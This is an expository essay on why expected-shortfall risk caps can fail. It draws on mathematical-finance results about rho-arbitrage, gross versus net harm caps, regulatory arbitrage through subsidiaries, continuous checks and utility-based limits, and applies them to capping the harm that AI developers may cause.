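An arbitrage, in the usual sense, is a position that costs nothing, may make money and cannot lose any. Armstrong and Brigo define a weaker kind. For a risk measure ρ, a ρ-arbitrage is a position X that costs nothing (or less), has a risk ρ(X) of zero or less, and may make a profit. It may also lose a great deal of money, as long as ρ(X) remains zero or less. The position that gains b or loses 9b is an ES-arbitrage if the market prices the loss as if it had a 10% probability.

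They call a limit ineffective if a risk-neutral trader with limited liability can stay within it and still make his average gain as large as he likes. This must hold for any budget, even if he starts in debt and the position has to clear the debt first. Such a trader is the worst case for a regulator, so an ineffective limit may still restrain someone less reckless. Their main theorem is that, in a market where price is proportional to quantity, a limit based on a coherent risk measure ρ is ineffective exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage.

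One half of the proof fits on a line. A trader who already holds a position Y adds λ units of the ρ-arbitrage X. His risk is now

ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + ρ(λX) = ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

The first step uses sub-additivity, the second uses positive homogeneity, and the last holds because ρ(X) is zero or less. The addition costs nothing and doesn't raise his measured risk, however large λ is, while his average gain grows without limit as λ increases.

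For the other half, suppose a limit R is ineffective. The trader can then find a position within the limit that pays him R at the start and still has a large average gain. He keeps the R as cash, which lowers his measured risk by R, to zero or less. The cash and the position together cost nothing and may make a profit, so they form a ρ-arbitrage.

The size of the limit is therefore irrelevant. In a given market, either every limit based on ρ is ineffective or none is. If a $10 billion limit does not restrain such a trader, a $1 billion limit will not either.

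The proof shows why Armstrong and Brigo blame positive homogeneity. Under this property, a position with no measured risk still has none at a million times the size. Regulators like the property because it seems to treat large and small firms alike. Armstrong and Brigo reply that a large institution should be able to manage risk better than a small one, so it is reasonable to hold institutions to stricter standards as they grow.

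In *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) examine whether a risk measure assigns positive risk to every position that can lose money, once the position is large enough. This is a strict requirement for a positively homogeneous measure, which meets it only if it assigns positive risk to every such position at any size. A regulator who used such a measure with a limit of zero would have to forbid every position that could lose money. ES and VaR both fail the test.

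Replacing ES with another measure of the same kind would not solve the problem. Herdegen and Khan prove that for any positively homogeneous measure less strict than looking only at the worst possible outcome, the limit fails in at least one market without true arbitrage. They do not show how common such markets are.

A trader can exploit the weakness even without limited liability. Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, give the example of a safe bond and a risky one that may default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risky bond has a 0.1% chance of defaulting and returning 50 percentage points less than the safe bond, and otherwise returns a premium over it. If the premium is above 5.6 points, borrowing at the safe rate to buy more of the risky bond lowers an investor's ES at the 1% tail level. An investor who cares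 only about his average wealth will then borrow as much as he can. A premium of 5.6 points is very generous, however, at about 111 times the 0.05 points that would cover the average loss from default.

According to Baggiani and colleagues, a limit is certain to work in every market without arbitrage only if either the risk measure or the investor's own utility penalises large losses heavily enough. ES does not, so a limit based on it depends on the investor's utility. For S-shaped utility functions built from powers, the utility is a sufficient safeguard when the power for losses is higher than the power for gains. The limited-liability payoff provides no safeguard because it does not penalise large losses.

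An investor with the higher power for losses eventually stops enlarging any one gamble. In Armstrong and Brigo's 2017 theorem, even this investor escapes the cap, because he can keep exchanging his gamble for one with a rarer and larger disaster. That requires an endless supply of different gambles, which the markets that Baggiani and colleagues study don't offer because they have a finite number of assets.

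### Normal returns and stock options

In 2020 Armstrong and Brigo tested how often an ES-arbitrage would exist in less idealised markets. They started with the market of classical portfolio theory, in which returns follow a normal distribution. At a tail level of 1%, the ES of a position in this market is 2.665 times its standard deviation, minus its average return. An ES-arbitrage therefore exists only if some portfolio's average return above the interest rate is at least 2.665 times its standard deviation. They consider that unrealistic for investments of a year or less.

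A 1% cap would therefore work in this market. A portfolio with an average return of 5% above the interest rate and a standard deviation of 10% has an ES of about 21.7% of the sum invested. If the investor borrows to double the position, the ES doubles too, and he soon reaches the limit. Because returns follow a bell curve, he can't increase the likely gain without also increasing the losses in the tail.

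A cap fails more easily at a higher tail level, because the average then includes more of the ordinary gains. Herdegen and Khan calculate that if the best available ratio of return to standard deviation is 2.5, an ES limit fails at any tail level above about 1.6%. A limit at the Basel rules' tail level of 2.5% would therefore fail, though a ratio of 2.5 is very high.

Options give traders much more freedom to shape their gains and losses. Someone who sells a put option on a stock index collects a fee and must pay if the index falls below an agreed level. If that level is far below the current one, the seller has a tail gamble. Armstrong and Brigo collected the prices of all exchange-traded options expiring on March 22 on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for each day of the week beginning February 10, 2014. For each day, they looked for the lowest tail level at which some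 combination of options cost nothing and had a negative ES. They used the prices at which a trader could buy or sell, so the results account for the gap between buying and selling prices.

The options' prices were known, but the real probabilities were not, so the researchers tried two models. The first was a GARCH model, in which calm and turbulent periods tend to cluster. They fitted it to the index's past returns and simulated a million outcomes, twice, to see how much the answers varied. The second was a mixture of two bell curves, fitted to the option prices.

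| Date in 2014 | GARCH, first run | GARCH, second run | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10 | below 0.01% | 0.19% | below 0.01% |
| February 11 | 0.29% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| February 12 | 0.33% | 0.39% | below 0.01% |
| February 13 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| February 14 | 0.26% | below 0.30% | below 0.01% |

An ES limit that fails at one tail level also fails at every higher one. All the figures in the table are below 0.4%, so a limit with a 1% tail level would have failed on all five days under both models.

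The exact figures are less reliable. The two GARCH runs used the same model but gave very different answers for February 10 and 11. At a tail level of 0.01%, only 100 of the million simulated outcomes are in the tail, and chance has a large effect on which ones. Armstrong (2019), in *Expected shortfall is ineffective against tail-risk seekers*, cautiously concluded from the GARCH results that ES-arbitrage does not occur every day but did occur on February 13, the only day on which both runs gave a figure below 0.01%. His caution makes sense for very low tail levels, but it would not help a regulator with a 1% cap.

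The mixture results are harder to interpret. Armstrong and Brigo used this model to test whether ES-arbitrage would survive if the real probabilities were very close to the market's, not as a realistic forecast. It survived on every day. If the two sets of probabilities had matched exactly, the ratio between them would have been 1 everywhere, far below 1/p. But a fitted curve never matches every price, and where the model gives an index level almost no probability, a small error in the price can produce a very large ratio. Some of these opportunities may therefore have existed only in the model, though they would still have passed a limit that a regulator calculated with the same model.

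The test covers a single week and one expiry date. It shows that suitable combinations of options existed at the quoted prices, but not how many a trader could have bought before those prices moved. Even so, it counters the objection that ES limits fail only in textbook markets. Armstrong concluded that the outcome depends on how complete the market is and how far its probabilities are from the real ones.

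### What the result assumes

Armstrong and Brigo accept that complete markets are an idealisation, but they argue that anyone who relies on an ES limit should explain which features of the real world make it work and show that it does. They were writing about traders and banks, so applying their result to an AI developer is an extrapolation, and whether it holds depends on four assumptions.

This case against the cap assumes that gains offset losses. The position that gains b or loses 9b has an ES of zero only because ordinary gains fill nine-tenths of its tail. Herdegen and colleagues confirm that ES does register losses when a position has no gains. They also question mixing the two, since the gains and losses belong to different possible futures. A bank's customers have no direct share in its profits, so larger profits do not compensate them for a greater risk that it will fail them. For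 an AI developer, the assumption means that the regulator uses a net cap. A company with a 99.9% chance of a $10 billion profit and a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $90 billion of net harm would then have an ES of zero at the 1% tail level. If its likely profit rose to $20 billion, it could run a 0.1% risk of $180 billion in net harm and still have an ES of zero.

The trader must also be able to enlarge his position freely. Armstrong and Brigo assume that he can buy any quantity at the same price. Baggiani and colleagues note that a limit on borrowing is often enough to stop positions from growing indefinitely. An AI developer would need a project that it could scale up without changing the probability of disaster, so that serving ten times as many customers, for example, would bring ten times the profit and ten times the possible harm. To follow the 2017 theorem, it would also need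 a choice of projects with ever rarer and larger disasters, all equally profitable in the likely case.

Somebody has to pay the trader a high price to take on the risk of a rare, large loss. In the options market, an investor who fears a crash buys protection at many times the average loss. The investor must also trust the trader to pay after the crash, which is easier if the trader works for a large bank. The people an AI accident would injure pay the developer nothing, so its reward for taking the risk would have to come from customers and investors, or from the money and time it saves by leaving out precautions.

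The same arithmetic gives the likely gain needed to bring net ES to zero. For a disaster with probability d and net harm H, that gain is d/(p − d) × H, where p is the tail level. At a tail level of 1%, a 0.1% chance of $100 billion in harm requires a likely gain of about $11 billion, which is 111 times the average harm of $100 million. A 0.01% chance of $1 trillion in harm requires about $10 billion. If the regulator instead allowed an ES of $5 billion, a likely gain of about $5.6 billion would be enough for the $100 billion disaster.

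Finally, the limit applies only to the final outcome. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, stress that the earlier results hold only for limits of this kind, and they propose continuous limits as a remedy. It makes little difference if the regulator looks at a shorter period than the trader, because the trader can buy options that expire on the regulator's date and put the proceeds into safe bonds until his own. For an AI developer, a limit of this kind means that the regulator calculates a project's ES once, perhaps before release, and does not recalculate it.

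## The case that a cap on gross harm still binds

The position that gains b or loses 9b passes a net cap because ordinary gains make up nine-tenths of its tail and cancel the loss. A gross-harm cap doesn't count those gains. If outsiders bear the loss of 9b, the ES of their harm is 0.1% × 9b / 1%, or 0.9b, which grows in proportion to b. Under a limit of $1 billion, the developer can't raise b above about $1.1 billion.

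Armstrong and Brigo's theorem requires a position whose measured risk is zero or less, because an investor can enlarge such a position indefinitely without exceeding the cap. When ES counts only harm, the only projects with a measured risk of zero are those that cannot harm anyone. Positive homogeneity, which undermines a net cap, then helps the regulator. Doubling a dangerous project doubles its measured risk, so a developer that keeps enlarging the project will eventually exceed the cap.

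### Counting losses but not gains

Some financial institutions already measure risk in much this way. A clearing house guarantees the trades on an exchange and collects a deposit from each trader in case he cannot pay. The trader keeps any profit, but if he loses more than he can pay, the clearing house may have to cover the rest. Cont, Deguest and He (2011), in *Loss-based risk measures*, argue that the deposit should therefore depend only on his possible losses. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange does this by taking the largest loss in a list of stress scenarios. They think a bank regulator is in the same position as the clearing house, since a bank's trading gains do nothing for the regulator when the bank fails.

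Their measure is close to a gross-harm cap, but it still lets gains offset losses within a single outcome. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion in a year in which its model does $6 billion of harm. Even if the developer pays for all of the harm, it has made no loss, so a loss-based measure would record nothing, although the full $6 billion would count toward a gross-harm cap.

A measure that ignores gains cannot be coherent, because coherence requires translation invariance, the axiom that an extra $1 billion in cash lowers a firm's risk by $1 billion. Extra cash makes an accident no less harmful to the people it injures, and Cont and colleagues give up that axiom. Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari (2014), in *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions*, argue that a bank's surplus in good outcomes should not help it pass a capital test, because the surplus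 goes to the owners and not to the people the bank owes. A VaR test meets this requirement, since it depends only on how likely a loss is, but an ES test does not. When bank regulators switched from VaR to ES, they began to count the size of extreme losses, but they also let profits offset them. Koch-Medina and Munari (2016), in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, conclude that ES rules do not necessarily protect a firm's creditors much better than VaR rules.

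Koch-Medina and colleagues also prove that, under a technical condition, the only coherent tests that ignore gains are those that forbid any loss in a chosen set of scenarios. Such a test doesn't limit losses outside the set, and if the set contains every scenario, the firm isn't allowed any risk of default.

A fixed cap on gross harm avoids this dilemma because it is not a coherent test. Any position that passes a coherent test also passes at a million times the size, whereas a project with an ES of $0.6 billion passes a $1 billion cap but fails if the developer doubles it. Armstrong and Brigo wanted roughly this when they argued for stricter standards for institutions as they grow.

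### How much harm the cap allows

Let H be the harm to outsiders in a year, which is never negative. Expected harm has two parts, one from the worst share p of outcomes and one from all the others:

E[H] = p × ES(H) + (the contribution of the other outcomes).

The second part cannot be negative, so expected harm is at least p × ES(H). It is also at most ES(H), because the average over all outcomes cannot exceed the average over the worst ones. Together,

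p × ES(H) ≤ E[H] ≤ ES(H).

If a regulator caps the expected shortfall of gross harm at K, and its probabilities are right, expected harm cannot exceed K. This follows from the definition of expected shortfall alone, so it holds regardless of what the market offers, the developer's attitude to risk or how much its owners can lose.

If the cap K is $1 billion and the tail level p is 1%, a developer's expected harm can be at most $1 billion a year, which would mean causing $1 billion of harm every year with certainty. If harm occurs only in the worst 1% of outcomes, expected harm is exactly p × ES(H), so it can be at most $10 million a year.

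A net cap also limits an average, but it is the average of harm minus profit. If G is the developer's profit, a net cap guarantees only that

E[H] ≤ K + E[G].

Under a net cap, a developer is allowed to cause more expected harm if it expects to earn more. If its profit G is certain, a net cap of K is equivalent to a gross-harm cap of K + G.

A gross-harm cap of K also limits the chance of harm of at least h, for any h above K. If that chance is d, and d is no more than p, those outcomes alone contribute at least d × h / p to the ES, so d can be at most pK/h.

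| Harm in a year | Highest chance under a $1 billion cap at 1% |
|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 billion or more | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 trillion or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10 trillion or more | 1 in a million |

A developer could not run all these risks at once, because each one alone would use up the whole cap.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits of this general form. It defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, counting harm to society but not the company's own business risks. Benefits are considered only when someone decides how much risk is acceptable. In the paper, a threshold can be a single pair of likelihood and severity, such as an expected value, or several pairs, which it says is much more common. An ES cap produces many such pairs from two numbers, the cap and the tail level.

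Anterola and colleagues credit Koessler and colleagues with recommending expected harm as the natural unit for misuse thresholds, and build their own thresholds on it. Neither paper proposes expected shortfall (ES), but a cap on the ES of gross harm would also limit expected harm and, at a tail level of 1%, would be up to a hundred times stricter about rare disasters than about routine harm. Anyone who wants to limit expected harm therefore has a reason to consider such a cap. The cap would share a gap in Anterola and colleagues' method, which does not use expected harm for AI systems that automate AI research because that ability could worsen many dangers without leading to any one kind of harm. For those systems, they propose watching the speed of AI progress instead.

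Koessler and colleagues would probably object to making an ES cap a strict rule. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and they warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator who took this advice would work out which combinations of capabilities and safeguards would push a developer's ES above $1 billion, then test models for those capabilities.

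Another objection is that a gross-harm cap can block projects that are worth their risks. A project with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm has an ES of $10 billion, ten times the cap, so it would be blocked even if it led to a medical breakthrough worth far more than the expected harm of $100 million. The regulator could respond by choosing a higher cap for everyone, but raising each developer's cap in line with its profits would recreate the net cap.

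The gross-harm cap limits harm rather than profit, while Armstrong and Brigo's definition of an ineffective limit depends only on how much the trader can gain. By that definition, even a limit on losses alone can be ineffective. In the Black–Scholes model, a trader could sell insurance against ever rarer crashes while keeping his average loss at $10 million. If the market overprices a crash a thousandfold, he collects $10 billion for insuring against it, and the model always contains a crash that is overpriced even more. His potential profit is therefore unlimited, even though the limit still caps the average loss he can impose on others, which is what matters to an AI regulator concerned about the public.

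### Rarer and larger disasters

The same bound shows what the cap still allows. The three projects in the table below each have an ES of exactly $1 billion at a tail level of 1%, so they all just meet the cap. The developer has $100 billion to lose.

| Chance and size of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability | Expected harm without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 0 |
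| 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 0 |
| 1-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion | $10 million | $100,000 | $9.9 million |

The developer has no financial reason to prefer a $100 billion disaster to a $1 billion one, because it could pay for either. Beyond $100 billion, each increase in size costs it nothing, and the matching fall in probability lowers its expected liability. A $100 billion disaster and a $10 trillion one count equally under the cap, but limited liability makes the larger one cheaper for the developer.

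This is asset substitution within the cap. Suppose the project that could do $10 trillion of harm earns $5 million a year less than the project that could do $100 billion. The owners still gain $4.9 million by choosing the first project, because they save $9.9 million in expected liability. Victims lose $9.9 million in expected compensation, and total value falls by $5 million. A smaller developer has the same incentive at lower levels of harm. If it has only $1 billion to lose, its expected liability falls from $10 million to $100,000 when it moves from a project that could do $1 billion of harm to one that could do $100 billion.

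However, the incentive is small, because limited liability can never save the owners more than the project's expected harm, and for rare disasters the cap limits that to $10 million a year. A company with $100 billion is unlikely to redesign its research for that. The greater danger is that the company will drift towards extreme harm for unrelated reasons. For example, it might run all its customers' AI agents on one shared system instead of a hundred separate ones because this is cheaper. If failures then become a hundred times rarer and a hundred times larger, neither the cap nor the prospect of damages gives the company a reason to reconsider.

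The cap does discourage the early part of this shift. Suppose expected harm stays at $10 million a year. The ES is $10 million if the harm is certain, $100 million if there is a 10% chance of $100 million in harm, and $1 billion if there is a 1% chance of $1 billion. Concentrating harm in rarer events therefore raises the ES until their probability falls to the 1% tail level. Below that, the ES stays at $1 billion however rare and large the disaster becomes. A regulator could lower the tail level to 0.01%, but the ES would still stop rising once the probability fell to 0.01%.

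The cap also gives a developer a reason to take precautions that it would not take under liability alone. The firm with the hasty project in the first section refused to spend 10 on halving the chance of an accident, because doing so would save its owners only about 0.4. If a cap limits the project's scale, the same precaution lets the firm double that scale, which it may well think worth 10. Halving the harm of an accident would have the same effect on the ES, so the cap rewards containing a disaster as much as preventing one. Liability gives the owners no reason to contain a disaster once it is large enough to ruin the firm.

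### Whether society should mind

Someone who cares only about expected harm would be indifferent between the three projects. Indifference makes sense for a government that oversees many independent risks of moderate size. If it faces ten thousand independent 1% chances of losing $1 billion, the total loss will usually be fairly close to the average of $100 billion. Indifference makes less sense for a loss of $10 trillion, which is nearly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. There is no collection of similar risks to average it out, and no unaffected outsider is rich enough to pay for the damage.

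Armstrong and Brigo's cautious regulator, whose dislike of a loss L grows as L^η with η above 1, can also represent a whole society. Suppose η is 1.5 and harm is measured in billions of dollars. The 1% chance of $1 billion then counts as 0.01, the 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 billion as 0.1, and the 1-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion as 1. This society therefore gives each risk ten times the weight of the one before, even though it is a hundred times less likely.

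Their general result for net caps partly survives here. If a developer uses up a gross-harm cap of K with a single disaster of probability d, where d is less than p, the harm is pK/d, and society's average dislike is

d × (pK/d)^η = (pK)^η × d^(1−η).

Because 1 − η is negative, this grows without limit as d approaches zero. If a society is even slightly averse to risk, a cap on ES does not limit how bad a permitted project can be, unless harm has a maximum. One proposed remedy is to use measures that penalise severity more heavily.

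Harm has a maximum if the worst possible event is everyone's death and the regulator puts a finite value on each life. At $10 million per life, the $10 million of expected harm that the cap allows from rare disasters amounts to one expected death a year. The developer could run a 1% annual chance of killing 100 people, or about a 1 in 8 billion annual chance of killing all 8 billion.

That is stricter than some existing standards. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million per plant per year. An AI project with just under a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone would meet this standard for each individual, but its expected toll would be nearly 8,000 deaths a year and its ES would be close to $8 trillion, far above a $1 billion cap. The standard suits nuclear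 plants because an accident at one does not threaten everyone at once.

The cap therefore gives extinction great weight if the regulator counts every death. But it treats a chance of extinction and a chance of 100 deaths as equally bad when the expected number of deaths is the same, which many people would reject. After 100 deaths, but not after extinction, investigators can find the cause, courts can order compensation and the regulator can change the rules, which makes the next accident less likely. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, which the regulator leaves out if it values only living people. The regulator could add a value for those lives, but the permitted chance of extinction would then depend almost entirely on that value, which philosophers dispute.

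Irreversible damage short of extinction raises the same difficulty. Putting a dollar figure on the loss of an ecosystem or of democratic government assumes that some amount of money would make up for it. If no amount would, the calculation understates the harm, and the cap allows too high a chance of it.

### Splitting the firm

Firms can also weaken a cap that applies to each company by creating more companies. Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, studies firms that divide their business among subsidiaries to reduce the total capital that regulators demand. He calls this reduction regulatory arbitrage. Herdegen and Khan distinguish it from ρ-arbitrage, which depends on what the market offers rather than on how a firm divides itself.

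VaR is extremely vulnerable to splitting. Suppose the tail level is 1% and a firm facing a large loss sets up 101 subsidiaries. It divides all possible circumstances into 101 equally likely sets and makes each subsidiary responsible for the loss in one set. Each subsidiary then has less than a 1% chance of losing anything, so its VaR is zero, although together they bear the whole loss. The subsidiaries can even push the sum of their VaRs below zero by betting against one another, so that each is likely to win a little and very unlikely to lose a lot. In a slightly different framework, Righi and Moresco (2020), in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, calculate that 102 pieces are enough to make the sum as low as the firm likes.

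The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers rely on VaR. *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (2017) proves that a sophisticated insurer with enough subsidiaries could avoid VaR-based requirements completely, unless regulators also calculate them for the group as a whole.

ES does not have this weakness because it is sub-additive, which means that a firm cannot reduce its total ES by dividing its business. Wang shows that a risk measure is immune to splitting exactly when it is sub-additive. A bank that must hold capital in proportion to its ES therefore cannot lower its capital requirement by splitting.

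A developer under a fixed cap gains by splitting into subsidiaries, because the regulator compares each company's ES with the cap and does not add the figures together. A developer with a 0.1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm has an ES of $10 billion, ten times a $1 billion cap. If it splits into ten subsidiaries, each with a 0.1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, every subsidiary has an ES of $1 billion and passes. The group's ES is still $10 billion if the ten accidents would happen together, as they might if all the subsidiaries used the same flawed model.

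Splitting can also reduce what the owners stand to lose. Suppose the developer has $100 billion and splits it equally among ten subsidiaries, each with a separate 1-in-10,000 chance a year of doing $100 billion of harm. Each again has an ES of $1 billion. Before the split, the developer had a 0.1% chance of paying $100 billion, so its expected liability was $100 million a year. Afterwards, an accident costs the owners only the $10 billion in the subsidiary that caused it, unless a court makes the parent company pay. Their expected liability falls to $10 million a year, while the public faces almost the same danger.

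The regulator can prevent this by applying one cap to everything under common control. It would have to decide what counts as control, for instance when a developer licenses its model to a formally independent company owned by the same investors.

A group-wide cap does not limit the number of independent developers. Ten developers, each with a $1 billion cap, can together have an ES of at most $10 billion, because ES is sub-additive. This holds even if one event could cause all ten accidents at once. A regulator who wants to keep the whole industry's ES below $10 billion can therefore divide that amount among the developers without knowing how their risks are connected. If a new developer enters, the regulator must lower the others' caps or accept a higher total.

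## Repairing the cap with continuous checks and heavier penalties on large losses

A net cap can fail completely, and even a gross-harm cap lets a developer replace a moderate disaster with a rarer and much larger one. Researchers in mathematical finance have studied two changes that might help. A regulator could check risk continuously instead of once, or replace expected shortfall with a measure that grows faster than the loss.

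### One check at the end, or many along the way

The first evidence that timing matters came from Basak and Shapiro's work on cautious investors, whose worst losses can grow under a VaR limit. Their investor has to meet the limit only once, at the end of the investment period. At a tail level of 5%, he must keep his loss below the limit in 95% of outcomes. He can ignore the rest, and he chooses to ignore those in which protection is most expensive, usually crashes. As Armstrong and Brigo explain, he would have done worst in a crash even without the limit, and he lets that loss grow to pay for protection in other outcomes.

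In 2008, Cuoco, He and Isaenko reached a more encouraging result with a model in which the risk manager recalculates VaR as the investor trades, using the latest information. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a VaR limit applied this way can reduce the investor's exposure in all circumstances. The investor would have to hold a large position while prices were falling to lose a great deal in a crash, and continuous checks would detect that position.

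Both models assume a cautious investor. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether continuous checks would also restrain a tail-risk seeker.

### A continuous limit on a share trader

In the model, a trader divides his money between one stock and a safe account, and can change the split at any moment. The stock price follows the Black–Scholes model. At every moment, a risk manager calculates the expected shortfall of the trader's result over a fixed review window, assuming that he keeps his present holding throughout. This expected shortfall must stay below a limit R.

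Ignoring interest, the ES of a holding worth Π at a 1% tail level is

ES = Π × (2.665 × σ√Δ − μΔ),

where μ is the share's expected annual return, σ its annual volatility and Δ the window in years. If the bracket is positive, a larger holding has a larger ES, and the limit eventually stops the trader from buying more. If the bracket is zero or negative, buying more never raises the ES. The bracket is positive when

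μ/σ < 2.665/√Δ.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a continuous ES limit works if and only if the share's return per unit of risk is below a constant that depends on the tail level, the review window and, slightly, the interest rate. In their main example, the share has an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 25%, a ratio of 0.6. The window is 30 trading days in a year of 250, which gives a constant of about 7.7. The ratio is far below this constant, so the limit works.

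Because R does not appear in the condition, lowering it will not fix a continuous limit that fails, but shortening the window or lowering the tail level might. The window matters because the average return grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. Over 30 trading days, this share has an average gain of 1.8% and a standard deviation of 8.7%, so the average of the worst 1% of outcomes is a loss. The window would have to be almost 20 years long before that average became a gain.

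A tail-risk seeker can build a tail gamble without options by trading the share, buying more as the price falls towards the level at which he would lose. If the price is near that level close to the deadline, he would need an enormous holding. The limit forbids this unless the share's ratio is above the constant. In that case, the limit restricts only bets against the share, which his plan never requires, so he can carry it out in full.

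Armstrong and colleagues also show that a continuous limit that works is equivalent to a plain limit on position size. If R equals the trader's starting capital, he can hold shares worth up to 4.7 times that capital, and the risk manager could simply announce this figure as the limit. With two shares, the guarantee depends on a combined ratio that accounts for their correlation. Two uncorrelated shares with ratios of 0.6 have a combined ratio of 0.85. If their correlation is −0.99, the combined ratio rises to 8.5 and the guarantee no longer holds. Gains on one share then almost always offset losses on the other, so the pair earns a return with hardly any risk.

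A limit "works" in this sense if it sometimes leaves the trader worse off, which is a modest standard. A trader with shares worth 4.7 times his capital loses everything if the price falls by 22%. When he is losing money, he also tends to take the largest position the limit allows, because further losses matter less and less to him. Armstrong and colleagues calculated that a cautious manager would be slightly better off with a small limit than with the trader holding no shares, but would prefer the trader to do nothing once R exceeded about 130% of the starting capital. R affects how much damage the trader can do, but not whether the limit binds.

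### How options defeat the continuous limit

A trader with limited liability who can buy any option at its Black–Scholes price gets around the continuous limit. He starts with an option that will probably bring a gain but brings a huge loss if the share ends below a very low trigger price. He chooses the option so that the ES is well within the limit. If the share price then rises by a set amount, he sells the option at a large profit and banks the money. If it falls by a set amount, the ES approaches the limit, and he exchanges the option for one with an even lower trigger price and an even larger loss, which brings the ES well within the limit again.

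For a share like the one in the example, he can choose the two amounts so that each exchange has at most a 50% chance of leading to another. The chance that he needs ten or more exchanges is then below 1 in 1,000. Gamblers call this method a martingale, in which the player doubles the stake after every loss until he wins. A gambler usually runs out of credit, but this trader's limit never makes him stop, and he doesn't care how much he would owe if he failed.

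The share trader and the option trader want the same gamble, but a limit on position size stops the share trader because he would need a visibly enormous holding to build it. The option trader can buy it ready-made, and the risk manager sees only its current ES, in which ordinary gains offset the rare disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that stress tests, or the utility-based limits described below, may be better suited to traders with access to options.

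### Continuous checks on an AI developer

Armstrong and colleagues write only about trading, and the analogy with AI is loose. The closest counterpart to position size is the scale of deployment, such as the number of customers or running copies, or perhaps the computation used for training. If a model has 1,000 customers and can do at most $1 million of harm through each, the regulator knows that total harm cannot exceed $1 billion without estimating any probabilities. But if a single customer could use the model to start a pandemic, limiting the number of customers makes the disaster less likely but no smaller. A developer could also connect the model to a power grid without adding customers, much as the option trader changed the kind of gamble without changing its apparent size.

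Another difference is that share prices in the Black–Scholes model move gradually, while an AI accident might happen all at once. A short review window has no advantage against a sudden accident. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance per year of an accident that does $100 billion of harm, and the regulator applies a net cap of zero at a 1% tail level. With a one-year window, the developer needs a likely profit of at least $11.1 billion a year to pass. With a one-month window, it needs $0.84 billion a month, or $10.1 billion a year, so the cap is slightly easier to meet.

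A shorter window can also weaken a gross-harm cap. The same project has a gross ES of $10 billion over a year but only $0.83 billion over a month. If a regulator switched to monthly checks and left the cap at $1 billion, the project would pass, although its annual ES is ten times the cap. To keep the rule equally strict, the regulator would have to divide the cap by twelve.

Continuous checks also assume that the firm can reduce its risk when it reaches the limit. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can remove tools, drop customers or switch the model off. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can't do this to other people's copies. A later check might show that the danger has grown, but the regulator couldn't make the developer reduce it. The only useful check on an irreversible release is therefore the one made beforehand, which has to cover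 everything that might happen afterwards. A regulator could apply a stricter cap to such releases, or require a period of reversible deployment first.

For models that remain under the developer's control, repeated checks would still catch risks that grow after release. The trading model also suggests that a developer close to bankruptcy might take all the risk the cap allows, so the regulator should choose a cap it could accept even if the developer reached it.

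### Limits based on expected utility

In 2017, Armstrong and Brigo proposed their own remedy, which replaces expected shortfall with a different risk measure. The regulator assigns each loss L a penalty of L^γ, with γ greater than 1, and requires the average penalty to stay below a fixed level. If γ is 2, for example, doubling a loss quadruples the penalty. Gains do not offset losses.

The earlier position, which gains b with probability 99.9% and loses 9b otherwise, has an ES of zero at a 1% tail level, whatever the size of b. Its average squared loss is 0.1% × (9b)², or 0.081b². If money is measured in billions of dollars and the average squared loss is limited to 0.01, b can be at most $351 million.

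The trader could try to escape, as he does from an ES limit, by switching to rarer and larger disasters. To finance his gains he has to sell insurance against those disasters, so the question is how much money he can raise without exceeding the limit. If r is the ratio by which the market overprices each outcome, then for γ = 2 he can raise at most

√(average squared loss) × √(average of r²).

For other values of γ, Armstrong and Brigo show that the limit binds if and only if the average of r^(γ/(γ−1)) is finite, provided that the investor cannot reach his highest possible utility on a fixed budget. In the Black–Scholes model this average is always finite because, although the ratio has no upper bound, very large ratios are so improbable that they add little to the average.

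They emphasise correctly that even a very slightly curved penalty keeps the amount a trader can raise finite, but with so little curvature that amount can be too large for the limit to be much use to a regulator. For the share used earlier, with an expected return 8 points above the interest rate and a volatility of 20%, and a limit that just permits a sure loss of $1 million, a trader can raise at most $1.08 million in a year by selling insurance if γ = 2, but almost $3 billion if γ = 1.01.

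In 2020 Armstrong and Brigo proved that, in markets with a finite number of assets, a limit of this kind restrains even a risk-neutral trader with limited liability, unless the market contains a true arbitrage. If the trader multiplies his position by λ, his average gain grows by the same factor but the penalty eventually grows faster, so he cannot keep scaling up indefinitely. This remains true if the regulator gives credit for gains in proportion to their size. A heavier penalty can therefore repair a net cap without turning it into a gross-harm cap.

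ES fails Herdegen and colleagues' test of sensitivity to large losses, because some risky positions have no measured risk under ES at any size. Expected utility passes for many common utility functions, including some S-shaped ones, as long as the dislike of large losses eventually outweighs the pleasure of equally large gains. The test allows a risky position to have no measured risk at some sizes, because a bank that could never fail would have to charge its customers prohibitive fees.

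Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, find that an average penalty can pass this test in two ways. The penalty can grow faster than the loss, or the credit per dollar of gain can fall toward zero as gains increase. Giving no credit for gains is the extreme case of the second way, which helps explain why a gross-harm cap works when a net cap fails.

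### A squared-harm limit

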